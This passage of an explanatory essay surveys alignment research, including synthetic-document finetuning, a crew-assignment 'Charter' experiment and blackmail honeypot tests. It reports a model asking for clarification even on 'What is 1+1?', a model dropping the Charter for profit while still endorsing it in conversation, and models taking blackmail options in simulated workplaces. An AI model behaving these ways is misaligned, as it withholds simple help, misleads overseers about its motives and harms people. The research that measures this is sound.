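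The closest outside test of Anthropic's approach is Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about an AI with good traits, on advice-style conversations that demonstrated the traits, or on both. The conversations improved its results on all four safety tests, which included long arguments and tasks with tools, and the documents helped on most of them. But early versions trained on documents could list the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

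Google's researchers also accidentally taught a model to apply a behaviour too broadly. They trained it on many examples of asking for clarification when a request was unclear, and it then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was sensible, but the set included too few cases where the model should simply answer. The document that worked best explained when *not* to follow a trait and how to weigh traits against each other, although the researchers didn't test how much difference this made.

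Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well lessons from documents hold up. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs, and wrote a Charter meant to share out the work fairly. Suppose one qualified crew has sailed four times this year and charges 100 coins, while another has sailed once and charges 150. The Charter favours the second crew, while an AI that maximises only profit would choose the first.

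The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about the Charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the fairest choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive. When the fairest and cheapest choices later differed, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the Charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the Charter about as much as before.

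This may have been a reasonable inference, because the desire for profit explains all 8,192 examples, while the Charter explains only 98%. A learner looking for a single motive behind the examples should choose profit, much as one example about an email should persuade the boy that the diary rule isn't only about paper. The worry is that real training data contains mistakes, which could all suggest the same unintended motive without anyone noticing.

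A further experiment more closely resembled under-extension. The documents covered all seven of the Charter's clauses, but the fine-tuning examples required only five. The model learned those five perfectly. It followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the Charter. In a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the researchers also removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions.

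These results are evidence against relying on description alone, but they are a weaker test of teaching reasons. Much of the Charter is a procedure for breaking ties, such as counting how many runs a crew has deferred. Someone could understand why work should be shared fairly and still never guess that rule. The experiments also used relatively simple training, mostly with one run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect that AI companies have better methods.

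OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports another largely negative result. Researchers trained one model on stories about AIs choosing well and another on stories about AIs choosing badly. Each story also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. After further training in mathematics and coding, the two models behaved about equally well on most conversation tests, and neither was reliably better than an ordinary model at tasks with tools. But the model trained on the good choices behaved better in the blackmail test.

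The results are compatible because OpenAI's accounts were about AIs in general and were not followed by safety training, while Anthropic's documents described Claude and its values. But if stories about bad AIs help almost as much as stories about good ones, the moral of the stories can't be what helps. The researchers suggest that both kinds of story may simply make questions of good conduct more prominent to the model.

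### How much a clean score is worth

Claude Opus 4.5 never took the harmful option in Anthropic's honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this result covers only the situations they tested, and that their auditing can't rule out other situations in which Claude would do serious harm. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They experimented mostly on small and medium-sized versions of Claude, and they don't know whether the methods will work as well on more capable models or at other companies.

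The blackmail test has also become less informative. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on two of the published scenarios, and none took the harmful option. The paper suggests that the scenarios have been public for so long that developers' training now covers them.

*AM-Bench* (2026), a separate set of tests, grades a model's reasoning as well as its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well and reasoned fully about the situation in 85.4% of its responses, compared with 99.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer model came after Anthropic adopted its new methods, but a lot else changed between the two. When several other companies' models behaved badly, their reasoning was more often partial than full. Some of these models may therefore have missed part of what was at stake, unlike the model that mentioned blackmail and went ahead.

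Anthropic has since tested models in new simulated workplaces and still found concerning behaviour, even after making progress on the original blackmail test. To find out whether a model has learned the reason behind a rule, researchers will need situations where the reason still applies but nothing else resembles the original test.
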